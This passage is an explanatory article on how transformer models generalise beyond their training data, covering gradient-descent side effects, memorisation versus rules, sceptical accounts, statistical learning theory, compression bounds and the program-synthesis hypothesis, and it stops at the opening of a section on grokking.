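# Generalisation beyond the training data in transformer models

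## How a transformer learns, and what counts as going beyond its examples

A transformer is a type of neural network used in nearly all large language models. Developers train transformers on examples, mostly text. Generalisation means correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data. Transformers clearly generalise to some degree, since few of the questions people ask chatbots appear word for word in the training text. Researchers disagree about how far this ability extends, and about whether it comes from general methods learned in training or from a vast stock of stored examples and ways of combining them.

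### What a transformer computes

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it scores the relevance of the tokens before it, then adds information from them to the token's vector, weighted by those scores. In the text "37 + 48 =", attention can bring information about both numbers to the position of the equals sign. The feed-forward part works on each position separately and can use this information to compute something new, such as a digit of the sum. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

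All these steps multiply vectors by numbers called weights, or parameters. Large models have billions of them. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. A model can still learn a task from examples in its prompt, but this in-context learning does not change the weights.

In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and 1 per cent gives 4.6. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report a final loss of 3.88 for a language model with 14 million weights, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 48 for the right token. They report 2.03, or about 1 in 8, for a model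 with seven billion weights.

The loss depends only on these probabilities, so a model that has stored the string "37 + 48 = 85" and a model that adds the two numbers can reach the same loss on that string.

### One training step and its side effects

Gradient descent lowers the loss through many small changes to the weights. For a training example *i*, the gradient gᵢ is a list with one number per weight. Each number is the rate at which the loss on example *i* would rise if that weight increased a little. The step moves every weight the other way:

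new weights = old weights − η gᵢ

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, a small positive number. Using the whole training set for each step would take too much computation, so in practice each step uses a small random batch of examples or even a single one (Ren, 2025, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*).

This step does not refer to any other example, but it still affects the model's output on other inputs because every input passes through the same weights. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) contrasts this with an imaginary model in which examples do not interact. Improving on a training problem would not change that model's performance on any unseen problem, so it could only memorise.

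The size of the side effect follows from a short calculation. Take another example *j*, with gradient gⱼ. When the weights change slightly, the loss on *j* changes by roughly the dot product of gⱼ with the change in the weights. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) The change in the weights is −η gᵢ, so

ΔLⱼ ≈ −η (gᵢ · gⱼ)

with an error that shrinks with the square of η. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, made this quantity the centre of a study of generalisation.

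Suppose a model has two weights, η is 0.01 and the gradient for example *i* is (2, 1). If gⱼ is (1, 1), the dot product is 3 and the update for *i* lowers the loss on *j* by 0.03. If gⱼ is (−1, 2), the dot product is zero and the loss on *j* does not change. If gⱼ is (−2, 0), the dot product is −4 and the loss on *j* rises by 0.04. An update for one example helps another when the same change in the weights lowers both losses, and harms it when lowering one loss raises the other.

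The approximation is accurate in practice, at least on a small scale. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and compared the approximation with the actual change in loss at each step. The correlation was 0.978 across 100 random test images. The formula assumes small steps and plain gradient descent, so other training methods need an adjusted version. For long training runs, researchers usually apply it only at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying trained networks, warns that this may reduce accuracy.

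Garima and colleagues also proved that, when training uses one example at a time, the exact effects of all the steps on a test example's loss add up to the total fall in that loss between the start and end of training. If the test example was never in the training data, all of that fall came from steps taken on other examples, so generalisation by this measure is the sum of those steps' side effects.

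Ren explains what makes two gradients agree by splitting the influence of one example on another into a prediction gap, a similarity and a normalising factor. The gap is the difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer on the training example, so the influence fades once the model fits that example. The similarity depends on how the network processes the two inputs, which can differ from how alike they look to a person. "37 + 48" and "37 × 48" share almost all their characters but need different answers, so an update for one could easily raise the loss on the other. Garima and colleagues found a similar effect with images, where the training examples that most raised the loss on a handwritten digit tended to resemble it pixel by pixel.

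The agreement between gradients also changes during training. In the image classifiers that Fort and colleagues studied, an early update for a picture of one class helped only with other pictures of that class. Later, updates also helped with pictures of other classes. In a network that learned to sort images into 100 classes, this effect was stronger between classes from the same broader group, although the network had not been trained on the groups. When a network began to overfit, it kept improving on its training examples but got worse on others. The benefit of an update to other images then fell towards zero, even within a class, as the network picked up details peculiar to single images.

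Earlier training can make the gradients for different examples agree from the start of a new task. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compared networks already trained on language with randomly initialised ones as both were trained on numerical time series. In the language-trained networks, the gradients for different series agreed from the first step and the loss fell immediately. In the randomly initialised networks, agreement stayed near zero until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, and the loss began to fall only then. The timing suggests that agreement drives the progress, but it does not show what the networks retained from language training that was useful.

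Conflict between examples can become the main obstacle to learning. Mircea and colleagues trained language models with 14 million to 472 million weights and found that progress slowed abruptly early in training. Loss fell on some tokens while it rose on others, and the share of these changes that cancelled out grew from 0.5 to 0.95 during the slowdown, which by itself cuts overall progress tenfold. The individual changes also shrank, but this slowed progress by a factor of only 1.5. Larger models slowed down at a lower loss and improved faster afterwards. So a typical update to a language model improves its predictions for some tokens and worsens them for others, and unseen text benefits only from the improvement left after much of this change cancels out.

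### Memorisation, interpolation, intuition and rules

A positive side effect can come about in very different ways. Suppose we train a model on sums of two two-digit numbers but withhold some sums for testing. Examples withheld like this are called held-out data.

Memorisation stores particular training examples, so a model that relies on it can answer 37 + 48 only if it has seen that sum. Interpolation predicts a new case from its similarity to training examples. For instance, 37 + 48 lies between 36 + 48 = 84 and 38 + 48 = 86, and averaging those answers gives 85. A rule is a procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind, seen or unseen. One such procedure for addition is the schoolbook method of adding each column from the right and carrying.

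Intuition is a quick answer from learned patterns, without working through the steps. One possible shortcut for addition works out each digit of the answer from its own column and the column immediately to the right, adding a carry only if the right-hand column adds up to ten or more on its own. This is wrong only when the right-hand column adds up to exactly nine and receives a carry itself, because it then reaches ten and should produce a carry. For 4,999 + 3,001, the shortcut gives 7,900 instead of 8,000.

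| Question, after training on two-digit sums | Memorisation | Interpolation | Intuition (the shortcut) | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 + 36, a training example | right | right | right | right |
| 37 + 48, withheld | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4,731 + 2,896, far outside the training range | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 4,999 + 3,001, where a carry passes through nines | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

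Testing a model on withheld sums from the same range can show whether it has only memorised its examples, but not whether it is interpolating, using a shortcut or applying the rule. Testing it on numbers far outside the range rules out interpolation, because the model has seen no examples near them. Only questions on which the usual cue misleads can separate the shortcut from the rule, and a random sample will contain few of them. On random four-digit sums, the shortcut gets the whole answer right about 87 per cent of the time, so a model that used it would generalise, by any fair definition, to millions of sums it had never seen. High scores on new cases are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the rule, unless the tester has picked the cases to defeat the likely shortcuts.

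A wrong answer can also have several causes. The model may have a sound procedure for five columns but be unable to keep track of fifty, or it may make a single slip in a long calculation. It may also store the most common sums and compute the rest. A model that writes out its working before it answers, called a chain of thought, can go through the columns one by one even if it would have used a shortcut to answer immediately. Comparing its answers with and without the working is a way to find out which questions it answers by a shortcut.

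### How far beyond the examples

Researchers can measure the distance between two images. Fort and colleagues compared images as lists of pixel values and looked for the distance at which an update for one image stops, on average, helping the model with the other. Higher learning rates shortened that distance. There is no accepted measure of this kind for tasks in language or mathematics, so it is more practical to order cases by what is new in them.

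| Distance | Example with addition | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | A withheld sum from the training range | The particular pair of numbers |
| New combination | "Thirty-seven plus forty-eight", after sums in digits and number words in other sentences | The pairing of familiar parts |
| Longer input | Two twelve-digit numbers, after training on at most five digits | The number of steps |
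| Unseen part of a rule | A sum with a 7 in the tens column, after training without any such sum | A case that the rule covers and the examples leave out |
| New domain | Adding hours and minutes in a timetable, after training on plain sums | The subject and its conventions |
| Unsolved problem | A question about sums of whole numbers that nobody has answered | The answer itself |

The training distribution is the range and frequency of inputs from which the training examples came. A new instance comes from that same distribution. A longer input or an unseen part of a rule is out of distribution, meaning it comes from a different range or mixture of inputs. The remaining rows are usually out of distribution too.

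Training examples do not determine the right answer for parts of a rule that they never show. If no training sum had a 7 in the tens column, a procedure that treats a 7 there as a zero would fit the training data exactly as well as addition does. If a model still gets sums with a 7 in that column right, something other than fit to the training data must have led it to learn addition.

The rows are only roughly in order. A model cannot have memorised the answer to an open problem, but the solution might need only a small step beyond published work, and a model that easily combines distant ideas can still get a twelve-digit sum wrong. It is also hard to know what a large language model was trained on. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, point out that much of the training data is confidential, which makes it difficult to find a problem that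 is certainly new to the model.

### Four accounts of what training produces

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known sceptical account. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. It argues that the model has no access to what words are about because its training data contains only the form of language. The paper attributes models' success on tests of understanding to spurious cues in the tests, and says that carefully removing those cues exposes the lack of understanding.

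The phrase "stochastic parrot" has since come to cover several different claims, and they fare differently against evidence:

- Some people take it to mean that a model is a large table of which words tend to follow which. Bender and colleagues themselves set transformers apart from the older models that worked in roughly that way. A table of this kind has no entry for a sequence that never occurred, so success on withheld sums already counts against it.
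- Others mean that the apparent competence consists of surface patterns and will collapse when the inputs change. Tests can decide this, and the lower rows of both tables are the place to look.
- Others again mean that a model has no communicative intent or cannot answer for its statements. No score on any test bears on that directly.

The parrot paper draws on a 2020 argument by Bender and Koller, who gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 failed to complete them correctly, and they argued that the task was beyond any model trained purely on text. Later models' results showed that this prediction was wrong.

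In another sceptical account, *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) argued that models have real competence, but only near their examples, at "individual points in the problem-space, plus these points' immediate neighbourhoods". Ruthenis predicted that a model would do one task superbly and fail at a very similar one, even where any person who could do the first could do the other. Ruthenis also expected that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, would not carry over meaningfully beyond domains where answers are easy to check, and that reports of models innovating would prove misleading. Ruthenis said that AI solving mathematics might overturn these predictions.

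A common argument for this view compares training to fitting a curve through points on a graph. The curve is reliable between the points but can take any value beyond them. A large model's training text covers so much that the model can look inventive while staying between the points. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics, but a defender of the view can reply that the solutions combined closely related results that people had already worked out. Settling that requires comparing each solution with the earlier results.

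This account risks being empty. If a compiler rewritten in another programming language counts as a point between known compilers and known code in that language, it is hard to name anything that would count as outside. The account is informative only if its proponents say in advance which problems lie outside the neighbourhoods, because calling a problem "outside the distribution" after a model has failed on it doesn't explain the failure.

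Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues propose a middle position called context-directed extrapolation. They argue that a model applies regularities from its training data to new cases, and that the prompt determines which regularities it uses. Their example is a prompt with the lines "1 + 3 = 5" and "7 + 12 = 20", followed by "8 + 3 =". The model answers 12, following the examples, in which one is added to each sum. They take this as proof against the parrot account, since ordinary text nearly always continues "8 + 3 =" with 11. But the example proves less than they suggest, because a system that predicts the most likely next token from the whole prompt, including the examples, should also answer 12. The example does rule out a system that looks up only the last few characters.

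Their account predicts that models will do better on tasks when the training data held more relevant material. Performance should drop on unusual variants of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base nine, and models should stay close to what the prompt demonstrates. Much of the supporting evidence comes from GPT-4 and older models, although Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues say that the shortcomings persist in the early reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The account can also explain either outcome, since it attributes a success to training data that the prompt activated and a failure to data that was missing or that the prompt did not activate. Testing it therefore requires estimating the relevant training data before running the model.

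The remaining account is that training can build algorithms. On this view, some parts of a network, called circuits, carry out identifiable computations that work for a given kind of input, whether or not the model has seen that particular input before. A bolder version, the program-synthesis hypothesis, is that all of training is a search for programs that fit the data. If a model has an addition circuit, it should get 4,999 + 3,001 right as reliably as 37 + 48, and researchers should be able to find the circuit and break the ability by disabling it (bottom row of the first table).

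Olsson and colleagues showed that language models can copy patterns in sequences of random tokens. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the sequence, the models continued with B when A came up again. They could not have memorised random sequences, so they seem to have learned a small general procedure. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues dispute this, citing later work in which the ability weakened when the random tokens were rare in the pre-training data. They conclude that the supposed algorithm remains tied to that data. The finding is evidence against a flawless rule, but weaker evidence against a copying circuit, because training has seldom adjusted the vectors for rare tokens, and a sound procedure can fail on poor inputs.

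All four accounts, at least in their more careful versions, are compatible with success on new instances, so ordinary held-out tests do little to distinguish between them. Their predictions differ for longer inputs, parts of a rule that training left out, and questions where the familiar cue gives the wrong answer. Each account may also be right about different abilities of the same model, since gradient descent doesn't require the model to handle addition, copying and translation in the same way.

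## Statistical theory: why fitting examples can give right answers on new ones

Most tests of generalisation use new cases from the training distribution, such as two-digit sums withheld from training. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when success on training examples guarantees success on such cases. Its classical results cover only models too limited to fit arbitrary data. Large neural networks can fit arbitrary data and still do well on new cases, and theorists do not agree on why.

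### The classical guarantee

Suppose the training examples and all later cases are independent draws from one distribution. A model's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. For a single model chosen in advance, the training error is a good estimate of the true error if there are many examples. But training uses the examples to choose the model, and among enough models one will fit them by luck, just as someone will probably get 20 heads if a million people each flip a coin 20 times.

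The simplest bound allows for this by counting the candidates. If training chooses from K possible models using m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of those models satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

Even if each weight in an image classifier with 1.65 million weights could take only two values, K would be 2 to the power of 1.65 million. With 50,000 training images, the added term would be about 3.4. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so theorists call this bound vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing.

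Real weights can take far more than two values, so the classical theory replaces the count with a measure of capacity. The best-known measure, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a guarantee covering every distribution exists exactly when this number is finite, and the guarantee weakens as the number grows. If a class can fit all the training examples whatever their labels, a perfect fit is no evidence that the model will do well on new cases.

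Capacity is not the same as the number of weights. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have infinite capacity but only one adjustable number. They also stress that the theory covers the worst possible distribution, so a model without the theory's guarantee may still do well on the data it is used on.

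The practical advice was to use a small class of models, or to use a large one and penalise complexity. Such penalties, and other measures that discourage a model from fitting every detail of the training data, are called regularisation.

### Networks that can fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether successful networks lack the capacity to fit anything. They took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes and replaced every training label with one drawn at random. Then they trained the same networks with the same settings as before. One of these networks, with 1.65 million weights, gave these results:

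| Training labels | Regularisation | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | on | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | off | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | off | 100% | 9.78% |

Random guessing would get 10 per cent of the test images right. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On a much larger collection of images, a network fitted 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks could even fit labels attached to images of pure noise.

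In the random-label runs, gradient descent found functions that fit the random labels. This rules out the defence of the classical theory that, although a network might represent almost any function, gradient descent reaches only a small, simple subset of them. Regularisation doesn't explain the network's generalisation either, because switching it off lowered test accuracy by only about three percentage points.

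The network and the training method were the same in both kinds of run, so any explanation of the difference in test accuracy must also involve the data. In further runs, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. They were learning the pattern that remained while also memorising the labels that did not follow it.

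Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a further problem for the classical approach. Suppose that 10 per cent of labels are unpredictable, both in training and afterwards. No model can then have a true error below 10 per cent. A model that fits its training data perfectly has a training error of zero, so its true error exceeds its training error by at least 10 percentage points, however many examples it was trained on. Such a model may still be close to the best possible one, but a theory that attributes success to a small gap between the two errors cannot explain why.

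### Double descent and benign overfitting

In the classical picture, test error falls as models grow, because larger models can capture more of the pattern, and then rises as they begin to fit noise. Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that test error can fall again as models grow further, an effect called double descent. The error peaks around the size at which a model can only just fit all its training data, then falls, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

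At the peak, the model has few ways to fit the data, so it has to bend sharply to reach every noisy label. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, some of them smoother. Belkin's explanation is that training tends to find a smooth one. If a larger class of functions contains a smaller one, its smoothest perfect fit must be at least as smooth as the smaller class's. Belkin and colleagues reported the pattern in decision trees and other methods as well as in neural networks. Curth and colleagues have since argued that several of the other methods follow the classical curve when model size is measured better, but they did not examine deep networks.

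When a model fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts well, statisticians call this benign overfitting or "benign interpolation". Interpolation here means passing through every training point, not judging a new case by its similarity to old ones. Bartlett and colleagues analysed benign overfitting in linear models and simplified two-layer networks. They found that the learned function splits into a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a spiky part, which corrects the output at individual training examples. The spikes do little harm if new cases rarely fall on them.

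### An example with shared and private features

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how both parts arise. Each of N training cases has one feature that all the cases share and one private feature that no other case has. Every feature has the value 1 when present, so the model's prediction for case *i* is

s + pᵢ

where s is the weight on the shared feature and pᵢ the weight on the private one. All the labels are 1, all the weights start at zero, and gradient descent reduces the squared error.

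An update for case *i* raises s and pᵢ by the same amount and leaves the other private weights alone. The shared weight therefore collects the updates from all N cases, and at every moment of training it equals the sum of the private weights. Training ends when s + pᵢ = 1 for every case. The private weights are then all equal to some number p, with s = Np, so

p = 1/(N + 1) and s = N/(N + 1)

With nine cases, the shared weight ends at 0.9 and each private weight at 0.1. A new case has the shared feature and its own private feature, whose weight is still zero, so the model predicts 0.9, close to the right answer of 1.

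Now suppose that half the labels are +1 and half are −1. Their effects on the shared weight cancel, so only the private weights grow, to +1 or −1. The model memorises every example and predicts 0 for any new case. This is a small version of the random-label experiment, in which the model and training method stay the same and the change in labels causes the different outcome. The gradients of two cases overlap only in the shared feature, where they agree if the labels match and conflict if the labels differ.

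In general, the shared weight ends at the sum of the labels divided by N + 1. With nine labels of +1 and one of −1, that is 8/11, or 0.73. The private weight of the odd case goes to −1.73, so the model fits that case's label of −1 and still predicts 0.73 for a new case. If all ten labels had been +1, it would have predicted 0.91. Overfitting the odd case therefore moves the prediction further from +1, but its sign is still right.

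Saxe and colleagues studied a similar competition in deeper networks, under the name "neural race reduction". According to *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay reviewing this research, when several solutions would fit the data, the one the network learns fastest tends to dominate. Solutions that apply to many examples usually dominate because they receive more frequent and consistent updates than those that apply to only one. Depth can increase this advantage. In a two-layer linear network, a path's strength is the product of two weights, and each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so a path that is already strong learns faster.

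This is a reason to expect gradient descent to generalise often, even when nobody has designed it to. However, gradient descent favours whatever the examples have in common, which may be a sound rule or a shortcut that happens to work on all of them.

### Whether simplicity explains it

Many theorists describe these results as a preference for simplicity. In linear models this preference can be stated exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the data. In the nine-case example, its solution has a sum of squares of 0.9, whereas putting everything on the shared weight would give 1 and pure memorisation would give 9. Zhang and colleagues suggested this property as a possible clue to why deep networks generalise, but noted that it does not explain why some architectures generalise better than others.

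For deep networks the evidence is less direct. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a network with random weights is exponentially more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, proved that as layers are added to an idealised machine, the distribution of its outputs approaches one in which simple outputs are much more probable, before collapsing to the constants true and false. Both results concern networks before any training, so they apply to trained networks only if gradient descent behaves roughly like a random choice among the functions that fit the training data.

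Sterkenburg and colleagues object that newer explanations of generalisation appeal to "simplicity" where the classical theory relied on a theorem. The classical theory proved that a limited *class* of models generalises. The newer explanations attribute generalisation to an individual *model* being smooth, having small weights or having a short description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects these properties to true error without further assumptions. How simple a model is also depends on the language used to describe it.

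The nine-case example supports them. Suppose we record the shared feature as 0.1 instead of 1, perhaps because the units of measurement changed. The data contain the same information and gradient descent still finds the smallest weights that fit, but the prediction for a new case falls from 0.9 to 0.08. The preference for small weights led to good generalisation only because the useful feature was on a large enough scale.

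The explanation therefore still needs an assumption about the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three candidates: that the world is simple, that people collect and organise data in ways that put simple patterns into it, or that the assumption holds only in particular fields. They find the first too sweeping to explain much and do not commit to any of the three. The random-label experiment had already shown that some such assumption is necessary.

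### Compression bounds for language models

Compression bounds improve on the counting argument by treating models unequally. Before looking at the data, we fix a code that gives every possible model a description. If L(h) is the length of the description of model h, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true loss ≤ training loss + Δ √[(L(h) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

where Δ is the range of values the loss can take. L(h) is in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. The number of weights no longer matters in itself, because a huge network that compresses to a small file gets a strong guarantee. But the file has to be very small. For an image classifier with 50,000 training examples, holding the gap to 0.5 takes a description of about 4.5 kilobytes. PAC-Bayes bounds generalise the idea to a probability distribution over models. In place of the length, they use a measure of how far this distribution has moved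 from one fixed before training.

Language models raise a difficulty because the tokens in a document depend on one another, so the independent examples are whole documents. A modern model has hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Lotfi and colleagues nevertheless obtained non-vacuous bounds by compressing models more than a hundredfold. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, remark that such severe compression badly degrades the model. In work after obtaining these bounds, Lotfi and colleagues kept each stretch of training text fixed and asked what the average loss would be if the next token were drawn afresh, which let them count tokens instead of documents.

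Finzi and colleagues tightened that approach. Their bound depends mainly on the quantity

C ≈ (N/D) × b × ln 2

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and b the number of bits kept per weight after compression. The gap between the loss on redrawn tokens and the training loss is then at most

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by compression

where V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. In their worked estimate, a model has 20 training tokens per weight, three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000. The terms add up to about 1.8 nats per token, on top of a training loss of about 2. A loss of 3.8 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 45 for the right token, compared with 1 in 50,000 for a blind guess.

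A generalisation guarantee is possible because a model's weights can store far fewer bits than its predictions save on the training text. At three bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, the storage is 0.15 bits per token, while the predictions beat a blind guess by almost 13 bits per token. Except for passages that recur many times in the training data, stored text cannot account for this improvement, so most of it must come from regularities that many tokens share. This is strong evidence against the idea that a language model is mainly a store of its training text.

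However, the guarantee covers only a narrow kind of generalisation, in which a passage from the training data is followed by a different next token. It doesn't cover new prompts, and it applies to a compressed and slightly altered copy of the model.

*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* mentions a recent compression study whose bounds are still better for models with fewer weights, although larger models generalise better in practice. This happens because doubling the number of weights without adding data doubles C, unless the larger model needs fewer bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues avoid the problem by increasing data and weights together, as developers do when they want the best model for a given amount of computation. The ratio N/D then stays fixed, while larger models have steadier losses and degrade less when compressed. They found that the bound improves predictably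 with scale across models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. This helps explain why the gap stays small as developers scale up, but not why a larger model beats a smaller one trained on the same text.

### When storing exceptions helps

Feldman argued in 2020 that good generalisation can require memorisation, because real data contain many rare kinds of case. In the theories so far, memorisation is harmless at best.

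Suppose that 1,000 rare species each account for one in 10,000 bird photographs, or a tenth of all photographs in total. In a training set of 10,000, about 37 per cent of these species will appear exactly once. The model cannot distinguish a single photograph of a rare species from one of a common bird with the wrong label. If it stores the label anyway, it can recognise later photographs of that species by their similarity to the stored one. If it treats such photographs as noise, it risks misidentifying every later photograph of these species, which make up about 3.7 per cent of new photographs. Storing every label also means storing some mistaken ones, but these cause few errors when few new photographs resemble them.

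Storing exceptions separately can also protect a general pattern. A model that had to fit penguins into its pattern for flying birds might distort the pattern for all of those birds. Storing the penguins separately can avoid this distortion.

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a learner must both generalise and memorise. Each input is a long list of random numbers. Most training labels follow a hidden rule, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and takes the sign. The remaining fraction ε of the labels, the "facts", are random. The learner does not know which labels are random. Farné and colleagues test how well it recalls the facts and applies the rule to new inputs.

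A linear model cannot both learn the rule and memorise the random facts well. If it learns the rule perfectly, it gets half of the facts wrong, and if its weights are adjusted to fit the facts, they no longer match the rule. Kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to all the training examples, does better. In this setting, only two properties of the similarity measure matter. The number μ₁ is the strength of its linear part, which can align with the rule, and μ⋆ is the strength of its nonlinear part, which stores individual labels.

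For squared error, Farné and colleagues derived the ratio μ₁/μ⋆ at which the learner recalls every fact and also applies the rule as well as this method can. The ratio is about 1.03 when a tenth of the labels are facts and 0.83 when a fifth are, so more facts require a larger share of storage. At a higher ratio, the learner has to give up some facts to apply the rule as well as possible. At a lower ratio, it recalls all the facts but applies the rule less well.

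Kernel regression with squared loss can learn facts and rules together, but it learns the rule more slowly than an ideal learner that aims only at the rule. The ideal learner's error is inversely proportional to the amount of data, while the error of kernel regression is inversely proportional to the square root of that amount, so a hundred times more data cuts it tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Whether any network can match the ideal rate while remembering the facts is an open question.

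The theory covers methods with a fixed measure of similarity, but deep networks learn their own. To see what difference this makes, Farné and colleagues trained image networks to tell cats from dogs and added 1,228 photographs of cars with random labels. They then froze each network and refitted only its final layer, with varying amounts of regularisation. A two-layer network no longer reproduced some of the car labels at the setting that worked best on new cats and dogs, while a four-layer network still reproduced all of them at its best setting. The experiment does not establish that depth caused the difference, or how training produced the better representation.

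Good recall of training examples therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a general method, and a model can score well on new cases while still storing examples from its training data. Kernel regression, for instance, follows no rules but can do well on new cases purely by interpolation.

### Deep learning as a search for short programs

Under the program-synthesis hypothesis, the preference for simplicity is a preference for short programs. Furman (2026) sets out the case for this hypothesis in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, but does not claim the idea as original and describes it as common among researchers at the leading AI companies.

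The theoretical ideal behind it is Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. On any sequence, its total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant that depends on the predictor's complexity. No computer can carry out the method exactly, and even rough versions take exponential time. Furman proposes that gradient descent reaches similar results by other means.

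The most direct evidence comes from inside trained networks. In one image classifier, researchers found a car detector that combines the outputs of detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. A small transformer trained on modular addition, the standard example of grokking, learns a trigonometric algorithm. Furman also argues that the functions networks learn must have a special structure, because approximating an arbitrary function of a million pixels would take an impossible number of weights. Mathematicians have found families of functions that deep networks can represent with far fewer weights than shallow ones, and these functions tend to be built up step by step, as programs are.

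Furman also uses the hypothesis to explain the random-label experiment, arguing that a short program can produce the true labels, while random labels require a long list. This part of the case is weak, because the nine-case linear model shows the same contrast without searching for programs. The circuits are better evidence, but Furman acknowledges that researchers have rarely found such clean examples.

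The most serious objection in the replies to the post was that gradient descent misses some very short programs. One example is parity, where the input is a string of n bits and the answer depends on whether an odd number of k particular bits are 1. The program takes one line to write, but a network needs on the order of nᵏ steps to learn it, or about 10²⁰ steps if ten of 100 bits matter. The reader who raised this also recalled a study in which a network had to compute the parity of the answers to several simple questions about images. Learning failed at around four questions, but the network could manage up to 20 when it also received the answers to the separate questions during training.

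Furman agreed and added a harder case. Cryptography uses short programs whose output looks random to any efficient test. A large enough network could contain such a program, but if gradient descent could learn it from examples in a reasonable time, that would break the cryptography. The hypothesis therefore needs the restriction that gradient descent can find a short program only if partial versions of it already reduce the loss, so that small steps lead towards it.

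Another reader pointed out that every network is a program, and that all networks of one design have the same length. On this view, Furman should speak of simple functions rather than short programs. Furman replied that a network's weights implement an "effective program", which may be much simpler than the weights, and that two networks computing the same function can respond differently to further training. But Furman conceded that nobody has yet defined effective programs precisely, which makes it hard to test whether training favours short ones.

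The same reader doubted that a general preference for short programs could be the whole explanation, because architecture matters so much. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a plain network with 1.7 million weights fitted the ten-class photographs perfectly and got 52 per cent of test images right, while the image network in the table above, with slightly fewer weights, got 86 per cent without regularisation. A universal preference for simplicity would not predict so large a difference.

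A researcher trained in program synthesis thought the post merely restated the truism that learning a program is a kind of curve fitting. Furman answered that it claims the reverse, that what looks like curve fitting is in fact a search among general programs, which nobody would say of fitting a polynomial. Whether this holds for real networks is uncertain. *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, a post on a related question, calculates that certain idealised networks reduce to kernel regression, which is closer to polynomial fitting than to program search. The author warns that the calculation may be wrong and guesses that actual deep learning does somewhat better.

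### The limit set by the training distribution

Solomonoff induction needs no assumption about where its data come from, but it cannot be computed. Almost all the other results assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, and the bound of Finzi and colleagues also assumes that the passages of text are the same as in training.

Suppose the cases in the nine-case example are instead photographs of cows that share two features, the shape of the animal and a grass background. Gradient descent gives both features the same weight, 9/19, or about 0.47. A new photograph of a cow on grass scores 0.95, but a cow on a beach and an empty grass field each score 0.47. Because the two features always occurred together in training, no amount of further data from the same distribution would separate them.

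## Small transformers: when storing examples gives way to a rule

Statistical theory explains why training can favour a shared pattern over stored examples, but not what a particular transformer has learned to compute. If the task is small enough, researchers can work that out from the weights. They have mostly studied modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number P. With P = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. There are only P × P possible questions, so a researcher can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others.

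### Two accuracy curves

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 weights on modular arithmetic and similar operations. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 36 comes just before 37. In their best-known run, they trained on half of all the pairs for division modulo 97. Accuracy on the training pairs was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out pairs barely moved for 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after about a million. They called this late rise grokking.

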